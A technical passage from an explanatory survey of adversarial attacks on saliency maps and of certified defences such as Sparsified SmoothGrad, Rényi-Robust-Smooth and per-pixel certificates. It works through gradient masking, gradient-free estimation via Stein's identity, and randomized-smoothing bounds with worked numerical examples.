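Replacing a hard threshold with a smooth function only on the backward pass makes the gradient slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on the forward pass as well was sometimes many times weaker and sometimes completely ineffective. The softplus attacks on saliency maps use softplus on both passes during the search and still succeeded, presumably because softplus with a large β closely approximates ReLU. To work on both passes, a smooth approximation of a hard threshold would have to be just as close, and its gradient would then vanish almost everywhere again.

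There is little theory behind approximate derivatives. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) calls the simple version, which treats the derivative as 1, theoretically questionable, but notes that it has been the most popular choice for training networks with non-differentiable parts for 13 years. If an attack using an approximate derivative changes the real map, it has succeeded, whether or not the gradient was theoretically justified. But if the attack fails, the approximation may have been poor, and the map may still be vulnerable.

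Attackers can handle random defences with Expectation over Transformation, which computes the gradient for many noisy copies of the image and follows the average. It relies on the average of the gradients being equal to the gradient of the average output. The two are equal when the attack targets a ReLU network's prediction, because the class score is a continuous function of the image, but not when it targets a saliency map that jumps as the image changes.

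### A flat function with a steep average

Suppose the image is a single number x, and let h(z) be the step function, which is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. This function is the simplest hard threshold and also the gradient map of a network with a single ReLU unit, so the example covers both obstacles.

Now add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ and average. The population map is the probability that x + ε is at least 0:

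E[h(x + ε)] = Φ(x/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At x = 0 its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.1, the slope is about 4. If an attacker moves x from 0 to 0.05, the map rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a network, wrongly gives a gradient of 0 for the sampled map. Each noisy value x + ε lies on a flat part of h, where the derivative is 0, so the average over the samples is also 0. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through this example for robots, where a ball that hits or misses a wall produces the same kind of jump, and notes that the estimates also have no variance. An attacker who checks the result by drawing ten times as many samples will therefore get the same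 wrong answer.

The slope comes from the noisy copies that cross the step. If x moves by 0.001, about 0.4% of all possible noisy copies change from 0 to 1. In a map made from 50 copies, most moves of that size change nothing, and occasionally one copy flips. Backpropagation measures only the effect of an infinitely small move, which flips none.

*Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022), another robotics paper, makes the same distinction. Averaging derivatives gives the right slope for a smoothed ReLU, but not for a smoothed step. An explanation attack differentiates once more than a prediction attack, so it has to differentiate a step where the prediction attack differentiates a ReLU. An attacker who knows about the noise and follows the standard recipe for random defences, averaging over thousands of copies, can therefore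 still get no gradient.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp can still leave the attacker with a gradient of zero. If the ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, again with σ = 0.1, its derivative is 1,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. A noisy copy lands on the ramp about 0.4% of the time, which gives the correct average of 4. But with 50 copies, there is an 82% chance that none of them lands on the ramp and the attacker computes zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, meaning that the method is correct on average but usually gives the same wrong answer in practice. Widening the ramp to 0.1, the size of the noise, solves the problem by putting 38% of the copies on it, but the wider ramp differs visibly from the real threshold.

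Under the relaxed rule, values change gradually between the two cutoffs but jump at the lower one, by 0.60 in the ten-pixel example. Averaging derivatives captures the gradual change correctly but misses the jump, so even an attacker who uses softplus units and averages over many copies gets only part of the slope. This affects how much we can conclude from failed attacks in the experiments, described later, that used these tools on sparsified maps.

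### Recovering the slope without derivatives

A different formula gets the slope from the values of h alone:

∇E[h(x + ε)] = E[ε · h(x + ε)] / σ²

This follows from writing the noisy point as z = x + ε. The average is then the integral of h(z) times the bell curve centred on x. Moving x moves the bell curve but not h, so only the bell curve needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to x is the curve itself times (z − x)/σ², which equals ε/σ². The result holds whether h is smooth, a step function or something less regular. This relation is called Stein's identity. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) uses it to show that such an estimate is right on average, and *SmoothHess* uses it to get second-order information out of ReLU networks.

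At x = 0 in the example, negative draws of ε give h = 0 and contribute nothing to the average, while positive draws give h = 1 and contribute ε. With σ = 0.1, the average of ε · h is about 0.04. Dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives about 4, the slope that backpropagation missed.

For a saliency map, h is the thresholded map of one noisy copy. The attacker makes noisy copies of the image, computes each copy's map exactly as the defender does, and weights each noise pattern by the resulting map, so no part of the defence has to be differentiable. If a pattern tends to put the original top pixels into the map, the opposite pattern tends to remove them.

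In the one-number example, estimating the gradient with a typical error of 10% takes about 214 draws, while a smooth function with a usable derivative needs only one evaluation. Subtracting a constant from every value of h can reduce the scatter without changing the average estimate, because the noise averages to zero. Suh and colleagues subtract the value of h without noise. In this example, subtracting ½ reduces the number of draws from 214 to 57.

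Images are harder because they have many more values. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to the number of noisy inputs, divided by σ² and by the number of samples. If an image has d values and the step depends on only one direction in the space of images, most of the estimate is noise in directions that don't affect the step. Even with ½ subtracted, it takes about 1.6 · d copies before the noise is no larger than the true slope. A single gradient therefore takes about 4,800 copies for a CIFAR-10 picture and 236,000 for a photograph with 150,528 values, and each copy needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) similarly reports that methods that use only function values are generally slower by a factor of the order of d.

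This is why hardly anyone trains large networks this way. An attacker's task is easier, because they alter only one image and don't need an accurate gradient at every step, since the errors of many rough steps partly cancel. The calculation also assumes that the map is sensitive in only one direction, and a map that is sensitive in more directions is easier to attack.

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed that a budget far below these figures can be enough to attack ordinary maps. Its attack, AttaXAI, has the same aim as the one by Dombrowski and colleagues but computes no gradients itself. At each step it samples images from a normal distribution centred on the current one, gets the model's output and map for each, scores them, and moves the centre by the formula above.

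The attack used up to 50,000 queries per image, about one for every three values in the image. On 100 random pairs of images for each combination of model and map, the altered images kept their labels and their maps moved close to the targets. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. The plain gradient map was the easiest to manipulate, even though the networks used ReLU units, for which backpropagation would have given the attacker a gradient of zero.

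Bringing the map closer to the target made the change to the image more visible. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the remaining distance to the target map by about a third but more than tripled the mean squared change to the image. Tamam and colleagues also attacked only unprotected maps. Attacking Sparsified SmoothGrad would take more computation, because the model must process all the noisy copies each time the attacker queries a finished map. An attacker who has the model can avoid some of that computation by using the copies directly, since the formula needs the same noise that the defence adds.

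A gradient-free attack can also fail because it uses too few samples. One network that Gomes tested had ordinary training with a cap on the size of the weight updates. A gradient-free attack with 256 samples per step, on images with 3,072 values, left 41% of the network's predictions correct, while AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, left none correct. A certificate does not have this problem because it holds for every perturbation up to its stated size, including those that no attack has found.

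## What can be proved about a thresholded map?

An attack that fails after 50,000 queries might have succeeded with more. Levine and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on a search, so they defined R*(x, K), the smallest top-K overlap that any perturbation of L2 size up to ρ could cause. Computing R* exactly would require finding the optimal attack, which is infeasible for a deep network. They instead compute a certificate, R^cert, from the defence's noisy copies and prove that it never exceeds R*.

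The proof concerns the population map and requires only that the scores h lie between 0 and 1 before averaging. The scores can jump, have a gradient of zero everywhere, or come from a method that uses no gradients. Some other certificates do depend on the network. For ReLU networks, Lee and colleagues (2019) calculated the distance from an image to the nearest border of its linear region, inside which the plain gradient map does not change. That guarantee is stronger, but it ends at the first border and applies only to piecewise linear networks.

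### How far one score can move

Take one pixel i whose population score is p. Under the hard rule, p is the chance that pixel i ranks in the top ⌈τn⌉ of a random noisy copy. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. The function h stays the same, but the noisy copies now scatter around x + δ instead of x, so some points in the space of images turn up more often and others less often. At a point z, the new frequency divided by the old one is

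exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The term δ·(z − x) grows as z moves away from x in the direction of δ. Points further in that direction become more frequent, and movement at right angles to δ makes no difference.

Suppose the attacker could also choose the function h_i, as long as its average around x stayed at p. To lower the average as much as possible, the attacker would set h_i to 1 at the points whose sampling frequency falls by the largest factor under the perturbation, and to 0 everywhere else. These points lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The average equals p when the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, measured along δ. The perturbation moves the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖ in the same direction, so the average falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

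No network can do worse than a function that the attacker designed for the purpose. A mirror-image argument limits how far a score can rise, so for every h with values between 0 and 1,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ h̄_i(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where h̄ is the population map. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a score into a number of standard deviations: 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2. On that scale, a perturbation of size ρ can move any score by at most ρ/σ.

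The step function averaged over noise, the one-number example from the previous section, reaches this limit exactly. Its population map is Φ(x/σ), which changes by 1/σ on the converted scale for every unit of x. No function with values between 0 and 1 can change faster on that scale after averaging over the same noise, yet backpropagation through the step function gives a gradient of zero.

The boundary argument comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who proved it for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an image. Their lemma covers functions that output only 0 or 1, while a relaxed map also has values in between. Levine and colleagues therefore replace each score with a random output that is either 0 or 1, so that a score of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75. This leaves every average unchanged and lets them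 apply the lemma.

### When one pixel stays ahead of another

An attacker who wants pixel j to overtake pixel i can push from both sides, lowering i by ρ/σ on the converted scale while raising j by ρ/σ. That is where the factor 2 in the theorem comes from. If

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄_i(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄_j(x)

then pixel i scores at least as high as pixel j in the population map of every image within distance ρ of x. Levine and colleagues call the left-hand side the floor of pixel i's score.

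As an illustration, suppose pixel i has a vote share of 0.90, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03. On the converted scale, 0.90 is 1.28. Subtracting 2ρ/σ = 0.6 leaves 0.68, which converts back to 0.752. No pixel whose vote share is 0.752 or less can therefore overtake pixel i. In the worst case, a pixel at exactly 0.752 rises to 0.837 and pixel i falls to the same value.

Solving the condition for ρ gives the distance up to which the order of two pixels is safe:

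ρ = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(h̄_i(x)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄_j(x)))

This has the same form as the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived for the two most likely classes of a classifier. Class vote shares sum to 100%, so if one class gets 90%, the next can have at most 10%, and the radius is at least 1.28σ. Thousands of pixels, however, can each have a vote share of 90%. Pixels next to each other in the ranking may have almost equal shares, which makes the radius for that pair close to zero.

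That makes a map much harder to certify than a label. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for perturbations up to L2 size 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For saliency maps on ImageNet, Levine and colleagues worked at 0.03. The theorem of Levine and colleagues is still much tighter than the one they could get from earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues (2018), who derived guarantees for classifiers from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input.

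### Counting the pixels that must stay

Because neighbours in the ranking are so close, no useful guarantee can cover the exact order of 150,528 scores. The certificate for top-K overlap allows the order to change and counts how many of the leading pixels have to remain among the leaders. With the scores sorted from largest to smallest, R^cert is the largest i, up to K, for which

floor of the i-th largest score ≥ the (2K − i)-th largest score

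The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that an attack kept fewer than i of the original top K pixels. Then the new top K contains at least K − i + 1 pixels that were not in the original top K. These all ranked K + 1 or lower in the original map, and since no two pixels share a rank, at least one of them ranked 2K − i + 1 or lower. The i highest-scoring pixels in the original map each exceeded that pixel's score by the required margin, so they still score at least as high as it does after the attack. Since that pixel is in the new top K, and the proof breaks exact ties in favour of the i pixels, they must be there too. At least i of the original top K therefore remain, which contradicts the assumption.

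As an example, suppose ten pixels have exact vote shares of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 under the hard rule with τ = 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03 as before, and K = 4. For i = 3, the condition compares the third pixel's floor with the fifth pixel's vote share. The floor is 0.752, which is above 0.60, so at least three of the top four pixels stay there under any perturbation within the limit. If ρ doubles to 0.06, the floor drops to 0.53 and the condition fails. For i = 2, the second pixel's floor is now 0.67, which is above the sixth pixel's share of 0.40, so the certificate guarantees only two of the four pixels.

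In this form the certificate can practically never reach K, because for i = K it compares a pixel with itself. The proof would support a slightly easier condition that uses rank 2K − i + 1 instead of 2K − i. In this example, the fourth pixel would then be compared with the fifth and would narrowly fail, because its floor of 0.595 is below 0.60. On a photograph, the two versions differ by one rank among tens of thousands.

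### A guarantee from the median rank

A second theorem makes a promise about a single pixel, and the only thing it requires is the pixel's typical rank in the noisy copies. If pixel i's median rank over the copies is ⌈τn⌉ or better, at least half the copies vote for it, so its score is at least ½. Every copy casts exactly ⌈τn⌉ votes, which means that all the scores in the map add up to ⌈τn⌉. Fewer than ⌈τn⌉/L pixels can therefore score above L. Setting L to the floor of ½ gives

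guaranteed rank of pixel i ≤ ⌈τn⌉ / (floor of ½)

for every perturbation up to size ρ. With an enormous number of copies and a perturbation much smaller than the noise, the floor of ½ is close to ½, and the pixel is sure to stay in the top 2⌈τn⌉. Levine and colleagues use this as a guide for setting τ: someone who cares about the top K pixels can choose τ = K/(2n), and every pixel whose median rank is K/2 or better will stay in the top K. For the top 20% of an image, that gives τ = 0.1.

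At realistic settings the guarantee is weaker. With 8,192 copies, ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, the sampling correction described below lowers the floor from ½ to about 0.22. For a photograph with τ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that such a pixel stays within the top 46%. Guaranteeing the top 20% would require τ of about 0.04.

The same proof covers any rule that assigns points by rank alone, provided the points are never negative and never increase as the rank gets worse. The sloping votes of Liu and colleagues meet these conditions. Under this theorem, the hard threshold has the strongest possible guarantee because it gives no points to pixels below the cutoff.

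### Why fifty copies prove nothing

In practice the certificate has to work from a sampled map and allow for its error. Levine and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of q independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean. The chance of an error of c or more is at most 2e^(−2qc²). An image has n scores, and the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most n times as large. Setting this total equal to 1 − p, where p is now the confidence that the user wants, and solving for c gives

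c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) )

With probability p, every sampled score then lies within c of its population score. The corrected floor subtracts c twice, once because pixel i's true score may be lower than it looks and once because pixel j's may be higher:

corrected floor of z = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c

Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad gains little beyond about 50 copies. For a photograph with n = 150,528 and a confidence of 95%, 50 copies give c = 0.395. The sampled scores of two pixels would then have to differ by at least 0.79 to guarantee their order, even against a near-zero perturbation. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, the corrected floor of a perfect score of 1 is slightly below zero, so a pixel selected in all 50 copies cannot be shown to stay ahead of one selected in none. The map may still look clean at 50 copies because viewers overlook errors in scattered pixels, but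 the certificate has to hold for every pixel at once.

Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which lowers c to 0.031. The pixel with a vote share of 0.90 now has a corrected floor of 0.668, compared with an exact floor of 0.752. The possible perturbation accounts for 0.148 of the drop from 0.90, and the sampling error accounts for the other 0.084.

Reducing c further takes much more computation. Halving it requires four times as many copies, and c = 0.01 would require about 78,000, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Image size has little effect on c because n appears inside a logarithm. A CIFAR-10 image has 1/49 as many values as the photograph, but its c at 8,192 copies is still 0.027. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% also has little effect, increasing c for the photograph only from 0.031 to 0.035.

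Hoeffding's inequality also gives every pixel the same correction c, although the scatter of a vote share depends on its value. A vote share of 0.99 scatters about five times less than one of 0.50, so the correction is several times larger than necessary for pixels that nearly every copy agrees on.

The corrected theorem compares the sampled map of the image in hand with the population maps of all nearby images. This is useful in practice because a doctor may have a scan that someone has already altered, and the untouched scan is then one of the nearby images. If the alteration was no larger than ρ, the sampled map shares at least R^cert of its top K pixels with the population map of the untouched scan, at the stated confidence. The guarantee requires fresh noise for each map. If the software reuses the same noise and an attacker learns it, the attacker can fit the perturbation to those draws,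 and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

### The ImageNet certificates

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, using a pre-trained ResNet-50. They set K to 20% of the scores (about 30,100 values per photograph) and ρ to 0.03. They report the 60th percentile, meaning that 60% of the photographs had guarantees at least as good as the reported one.

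Two unrelated maps would share about 20% of their top 20% (some 6,000 values in each map), so a certificate well below that is vacuous. The bounds for scaled SmoothGrad were vacuous, and a variant that averages the squares of the gradients did no better. Its largest certificate at any noise level was 0.00023, which guarantees that about seven of the 30,100 values stay in place.

Sparsified SmoothGrad gave substantial guarantees, mostly because of clipping. Without clipping (γ = 0), the relaxed version still set the small scores to zero, but its certificates were nearly vacuous. With a small amount of clipping (γ = 0.01), they came close to those of the hard version.

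The reason is the size of the gaps between scores. Outliers make most scores in an unclipped map low, and the corrected floor of a low score is far below the score itself. At 8,192 copies and ρ/σ = 0.3, a score of 0.20 has a corrected floor of only 0.029. Below about 0.13 the floor is negative, so the pixel cannot be shown to outrank any other. In the earlier ten-pixel table of raw gradients, four of the five pixels that survive the cut have scaled scores of 0.20 or less, and zeroing the pixels below them cannot make a gap wider than those scores. Clipping the top two pixels multiplies every score below the cap, and the gaps between those scores, by five.

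Ties created by clipping barely weaken the certificate when K covers 20% of the map and the cap covers 1%, because the overlap bound doesn't depend on comparisons between pixels near the top. If K were ten, the same ties would weaken it substantially.

How useful a certificate is also depends on how τ relates to K. Under the hard rule with τ = 0.1 and K at 20% of the scores, if every noisy copy selects exactly the same pixels, half of the top K has a vote share of 1 and the other half has 0, tied with the rest of the image. The certificate then cannot exceed 50%, even though the map is very stable. The low figure comes from the mismatch between τ and K, so comparing certificates across papers requires checking both.

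### Inside the radius and beyond it

The proof does not use derivatives of the map or depend on an attack having failed, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Within the certified radius, the overlap with the exact map will not fall below R^cert, even if an attacker swaps in softplus units, approximates the threshold, estimates slopes from millions of noisy copies or tries every image. The guarantee can fail only if the sampling error was larger than allowed, which has a 5% chance of happening.

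The certified radius is very small, however. An L2 size of 0.03 is 7.65 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Within that radius, an attacker who has to save the altered photograph as an ordinary image file, where every value is a whole number, could change at most 58 of its 150,528 values, by one level each. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by up to 8 levels, which gives an L2 size of up to 3,100, about 400 times the certified radius.

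More noise would extend the radius, since ρ and σ enter the formula only as a ratio, but not far enough. With 8,192 copies, even a pixel with every vote can be certified against a pixel with none only up to ρ = 1.87σ. At σ = 0.2, the upper end of what Smilkov and colleagues recommended, that is 0.37. Raising every value of a photograph by one level, which no person would notice, is a change with an L2 size of 1.52. Under these settings, no map could be certified against that change, however stable the map was.

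This is a general weakness of guarantees that measure perturbations in only one way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper about certified defences for predictions, warn that an attacker can evade a certificate by using a different norm, and that such a guarantee is unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. They worry that the word "certified" encourages people to drop other precautions. With saliency maps, for example, rotating a scan slightly is a large change in L2 norm but a trivial one to a radiologist.

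Beyond the radius, or wherever R^cert is low, the certificate does not establish whether a damaging perturbation exists. Levine and colleagues say that their bound appears loose at the larger perturbation sizes they used when attacking the defence on CIFAR-10, where the attacks left more of the map intact than the bound guaranteed. Either the map is more stable than the certificate can show, or the attacks were too weak to find the damage. Between the certified bound and the attack results, masked gradients therefore remain as much of a concern as they were without the certificate.

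The certificate is probably somewhat loose. A pixel's score can change at the maximum rate only if a single direction determines whether the pixel passes the threshold in a noisy copy. To reduce the overlap to its certified value, an attacker would need one perturbation that changes the scores of thousands of pixels at or near that rate, raising some and lowering others. It is hard to imagine a trained network in which the same direction, out of 150,528, determines whether each of those pixels passes. The certificate still has to cover this case, because the proof uses no information about how the map is computed and bounds each pair of pixels by its own worst case.

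Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for models with many outputs, such as those that label every pixel of an image. Their certificate bounds how many outputs a single perturbation can change at once, instead of handling each output separately. For saliency maps, Liu and colleagues reported a tighter bound than that of Sparsified SmoothGrad.

Even where the certificate is strong, it covers only which pixels rank highest. Scores can change a lot without violating it, as with the pixel that may fall from 0.90 to 0.837, and the order inside the top K can change completely. The theorem also doesn't involve the predicted label, so the guarantee applies within ρ even if the perturbation flips the prediction, although Nielsen and colleagues want a good map to change visibly in that case.

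A certificate also does not guarantee that the map is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class, with an expected score of 0.75, for every possible input, so it is certified everywhere but useless. A saliency method can have the same problem. If h is 1 for the 30,106 values nearest the centre of the photograph and 0 for the rest, whatever the network or picture, then every noisy copy gives the same map, and the formula certifies 30,105 of the 30,106 values.

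## How far have later guarantees gone?

The certificate of Levine and colleagues covers L2 perturbations and gives a single number for the whole image. Liu and colleagues tried to extend it to other norms, especially L∞, which Ghorbani and colleagues used in their attack. Anani and colleagues kept the L2 norm and worked out which individual pixels are safe. Other researchers have looked for guarantees that don't discard the sizes of the scores.

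### A guarantee borrowed from privacy research

Converting an L2 guarantee to L∞ weakens it by a factor of √n, which is 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Liu and colleagues hoped to avoid this loss with Rényi differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if two nearly identical inputs give almost the same distribution of outputs, so an observer can't reliably tell which input was used. In privacy research the two inputs are usually databases that differ in one person's record, but Liu and colleagues use an original image and an altered one.

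The Rényi divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

E_Q is the average over draws from Q. The order α, a number above 1, sets how heavily the divergence weights outcomes that are far more likely under P than under Q. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical.

Rényi-Robust-Smooth is the rank-based voting method described earlier. For L2 attacks and Gaussian noise, if two images are a distance L apart, the distributions of their noisy copies have a divergence of αL²/(2σ²). No calculation on the copies can increase that divergence, so it also limits how much the rankings can differ. The points in each copy add up to 1, so a pixel's score in the population map is the probability of picking that pixel if someone draws a noisy copy at random and then picks a pixel in proportion to its points. The population maps of the two images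 therefore also have a divergence of at most αL²/(2σ²).

The other half of the proof calculates how much a map has to change before k₀ pixels leave the top K. The cheapest way is to give equal scores to the last k₀ pixels inside the top K and the first k₀ outside it, and to rescale all the others. If m is the original map and S is the set of those 2k₀ pixels, this change has a divergence of

ε(α) = −ln( 2k₀ · [ (1/(2k₀)) · Σ_S m_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)) + Σ_(not S) m_i )

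If the noise keeps the divergence below ε(α), fewer than k₀ pixels can leave the top-k set. The largest safe perturbation is the maximum of σ·√(2ε(α)/α) over α.

For L2 attacks this isn't necessarily an improvement. With the ten vote shares from the previous section (0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and so on), σ = 0.1 and K = 4, the formula certifies that at least three of the top four pixels stay under perturbations of up to about 0.023, at α near 3. The condition of Levine and colleagues certifies the same overlap up to 0.051.

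### The L∞ guarantee

Liu and colleagues report their main advantage for L∞ attacks, for which they change the shape of the noise by drawing it from a generalised normal distribution. Its density is proportional to exp(−|z/s|^b), where s sets the width. This gives Laplace noise at b = 1 and Gaussian noise at b = 2, and as b grows the curve becomes a flat plateau with steep sides. They choose b to match the norm of the attack, but for L∞ they stop close to ln n, where n is the number of input values, because the L_b size of a perturbation is then at most about e times its L∞ size. For a photograph with 150,528 values, b = 12 gives a factor of 2.7, compared with 388 for b = 2.

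The proof of this apparently large gain has a gap. Liu and colleagues derive the divergence for a single number with added noise, then apply the result to a whole image. The noise on each value is independent, so the divergences add up. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values, the total is 150,528 times the divergence of one value.

A counterexample shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose a saliency method highlights the left half of a photograph when its average brightness is below 0.5 and the right half otherwise. An attacker takes a photograph with an average of 0.495 and raises every value by 0.01. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes the average of so many values by only about 0.0003, so the method highlights the left half for practically every noisy copy of the original and the right half for practically every noisy copy of the altered photograph. The overlap is zero, although the formula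 guarantees more than 80% when K is half the number of values.

The problem is general. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, note that L∞ guarantees for classifiers smoothed with noise shrink as the number of input values grows. The L2 version of the proof by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because the squared L2 size already adds up the changes to all the values.

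Liu and colleagues tested their method with VGG-16 on VOC2007, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, using 50 noisy copies per map. For L∞ attacks of size 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their lower bounds on the top-K overlap were 67.2%, 50.8% and 27.1%. These are much tighter than the bounds for Sparsified SmoothGrad, which lose a factor of √n. Their attacks, designed against the plain gradient map, left overlaps of 67.4%, 65.6% and 62.8%. At size 0.02, the attack came within 0.2 percentage points of the supposed worst case, which would be remarkable for an attack aimed at a different map. Fifty copies are also far too few for a certificate that accounts for sampling error, so the bounds apparently treat the sampled map as exact.

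The measured gains don't depend on the proof. Against the same transferred attack, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept 66% of the top pixels with 30 copies and 61% with 15, while Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 57% and 48%. With five copies, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept more than twice as many. Ties probably explain much of this, because five copies under the hard rule can produce only six different scores, which leaves much of the top K to chance. Points that fall gradually with rank separate the pixels even with few copies. In these experiments they fell very gradually, with a pixel 10,000 ranks above the halfway rank getting 73% of the full points and one 10,000 ranks below it getting 27%.

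Rényi-Robust-Smooth was also better than Sparsified SmoothGrad at placing its top pixels inside the marked objects. This surprised Liu and colleagues, because people usually expect a more robust map to be less accurate.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

Anani and colleagues treat a saliency map as a segmentation, the task of giving every pixel in an image a label. They rank the scores in each noisy copy and label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". This works for any method that produces a map, with or without gradients. Each pixel then gets one of three results:

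- certified important, if the share of copies that label it important is above a vote threshold
- certified unimportant, if the share that label it unimportant is above the same threshold
- undecided, if neither share is high enough

On the converted scale from the previous section, a perturbation δ can lower a pixel's vote share p by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The share therefore stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Every certified pixel has a p above the vote threshold, so all of them share the same radius:

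R = σ · Φ⁻¹(vote threshold)

Anani and colleagues set σ = 0.15 and the vote threshold to 0.75. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, so R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10. They write the vote threshold as τ, which is unrelated to the fraction of pixels that a sparsified map keeps. The formula lacks the factor of 2 in Levine's theorem because it compares each pixel with a fixed level of one half, not with another pixel.

Within R, a pixel certified as important keeps the majority of the votes. Its share can still fall below 0.75, so a map of a nearby image may show it as undecided, but not as certified unimportant.

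If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 perturbation of size 0.10 lets an attacker change about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness level each, compared with 58 at the radius Levine and colleagues used.

The pixel certificate also needs far fewer copies than the 8,192 used by Levine and colleagues, because it only has to establish that a share of the votes lies above 0.75. A hundred copies are enough if a large enough majority of them agree. At the 99.9% confidence level that Anani and colleagues chose, a standard one-sided test on a single pixel requires at least 89 votes out of 100, and correcting for the number of pixels in the image raises that threshold.

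This also explains why, in their appendix, the share of certified pixels dropped to zero for every method when they raised the vote threshold to 0.95. A pixel whose true share is exactly 0.95 gets all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote can't prove that the share is above 0.95. Proving that would take a unanimous vote from at least 135 copies.

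### When the overlap is safe but no pixel is

Anani and colleagues object that a single bound for a whole image is too coarse because it doesn't show which pixels are stable. Whole-image and per-pixel certificates can give very different impressions of the same map.

In a hypothetical image of 1,000 pixels, each noisy copy selects 100 pixels, with 200 of the pixels selected in 40% of the copies and the other 800 in 2.5%. With σ = 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.03 and an exact population map, the floor for a score of 0.40 is 0.197, far above the other pixels' score of 0.025. Levine's certificate therefore guarantees that at least 199 of the top 200 pixels stay in the top 200. For the same perturbation, a pixel certificate requires a vote share above Φ(0.3) = 0.618. Each top pixel has a share of 0.40 for "important" and 0.60 for "unimportant", so all 200 are undecided.

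Both certificates are correct. The averaged map reliably ranks the 200 pixels above the rest, although each is missing from most of the individual copies. A user who wants to know which region mattered can rely on the overlap. But that guarantee depends on the averaging, and the 99.5% figure does not mean that the noisy copies agree about those pixels. Choosing K = 20% instead of 10% might let the pixel certificate confirm many of them.

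The share of certified pixels can be misleading too, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. In the example, 80% of pixels are certified, but none as important. If noise shuffled the ranking completely, each pixel at K = 10% would get 90% of its votes for "unimportant". That is above 0.75, so with enough copies the method would certify the entire image as unimportant. At K = 50% it would certify none of the pixels, so that setting is more informative for comparing methods.

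### Which maps could they certify?

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 validation images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence. Some methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), trace importance backwards through the network. Others, such as Grad-CAM, weight the activations of a network layer. The remaining two, Occlusion and RISE, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

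Every map was computed twice, once for the input pixels and once for the network's final spatial layer, whose coarse grid was enlarged to the size of the image. At the input, close to 0% of the pixels could be certified for most of the backward methods on ResNet-18. RISE did best, followed by LRP. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to pixels that keep the model confident when they are visible, so it already averages over many versions of the image. With 6,000 masks for each map and 100 noisy copies, certifying one photograph takes 600,000 runs of the network.

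The result on plain gradients matters most for this defence because Sparsified SmoothGrad averages thresholded input-gradient maps, one of the types of map in which hardly any pixel gets a clear majority. The noise level in this test (σ = 0.15) was within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad.

Robust maps were not always useful. To test localisation, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as important fell in the photograph of the class being explained. Random placement would score 25%. At the final layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels on the convolutional networks, but they localised no better than chance. Their maps at that layer were nearly constant grid patterns, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling,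 which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. Neither noise nor the content of the picture affects such a pattern.

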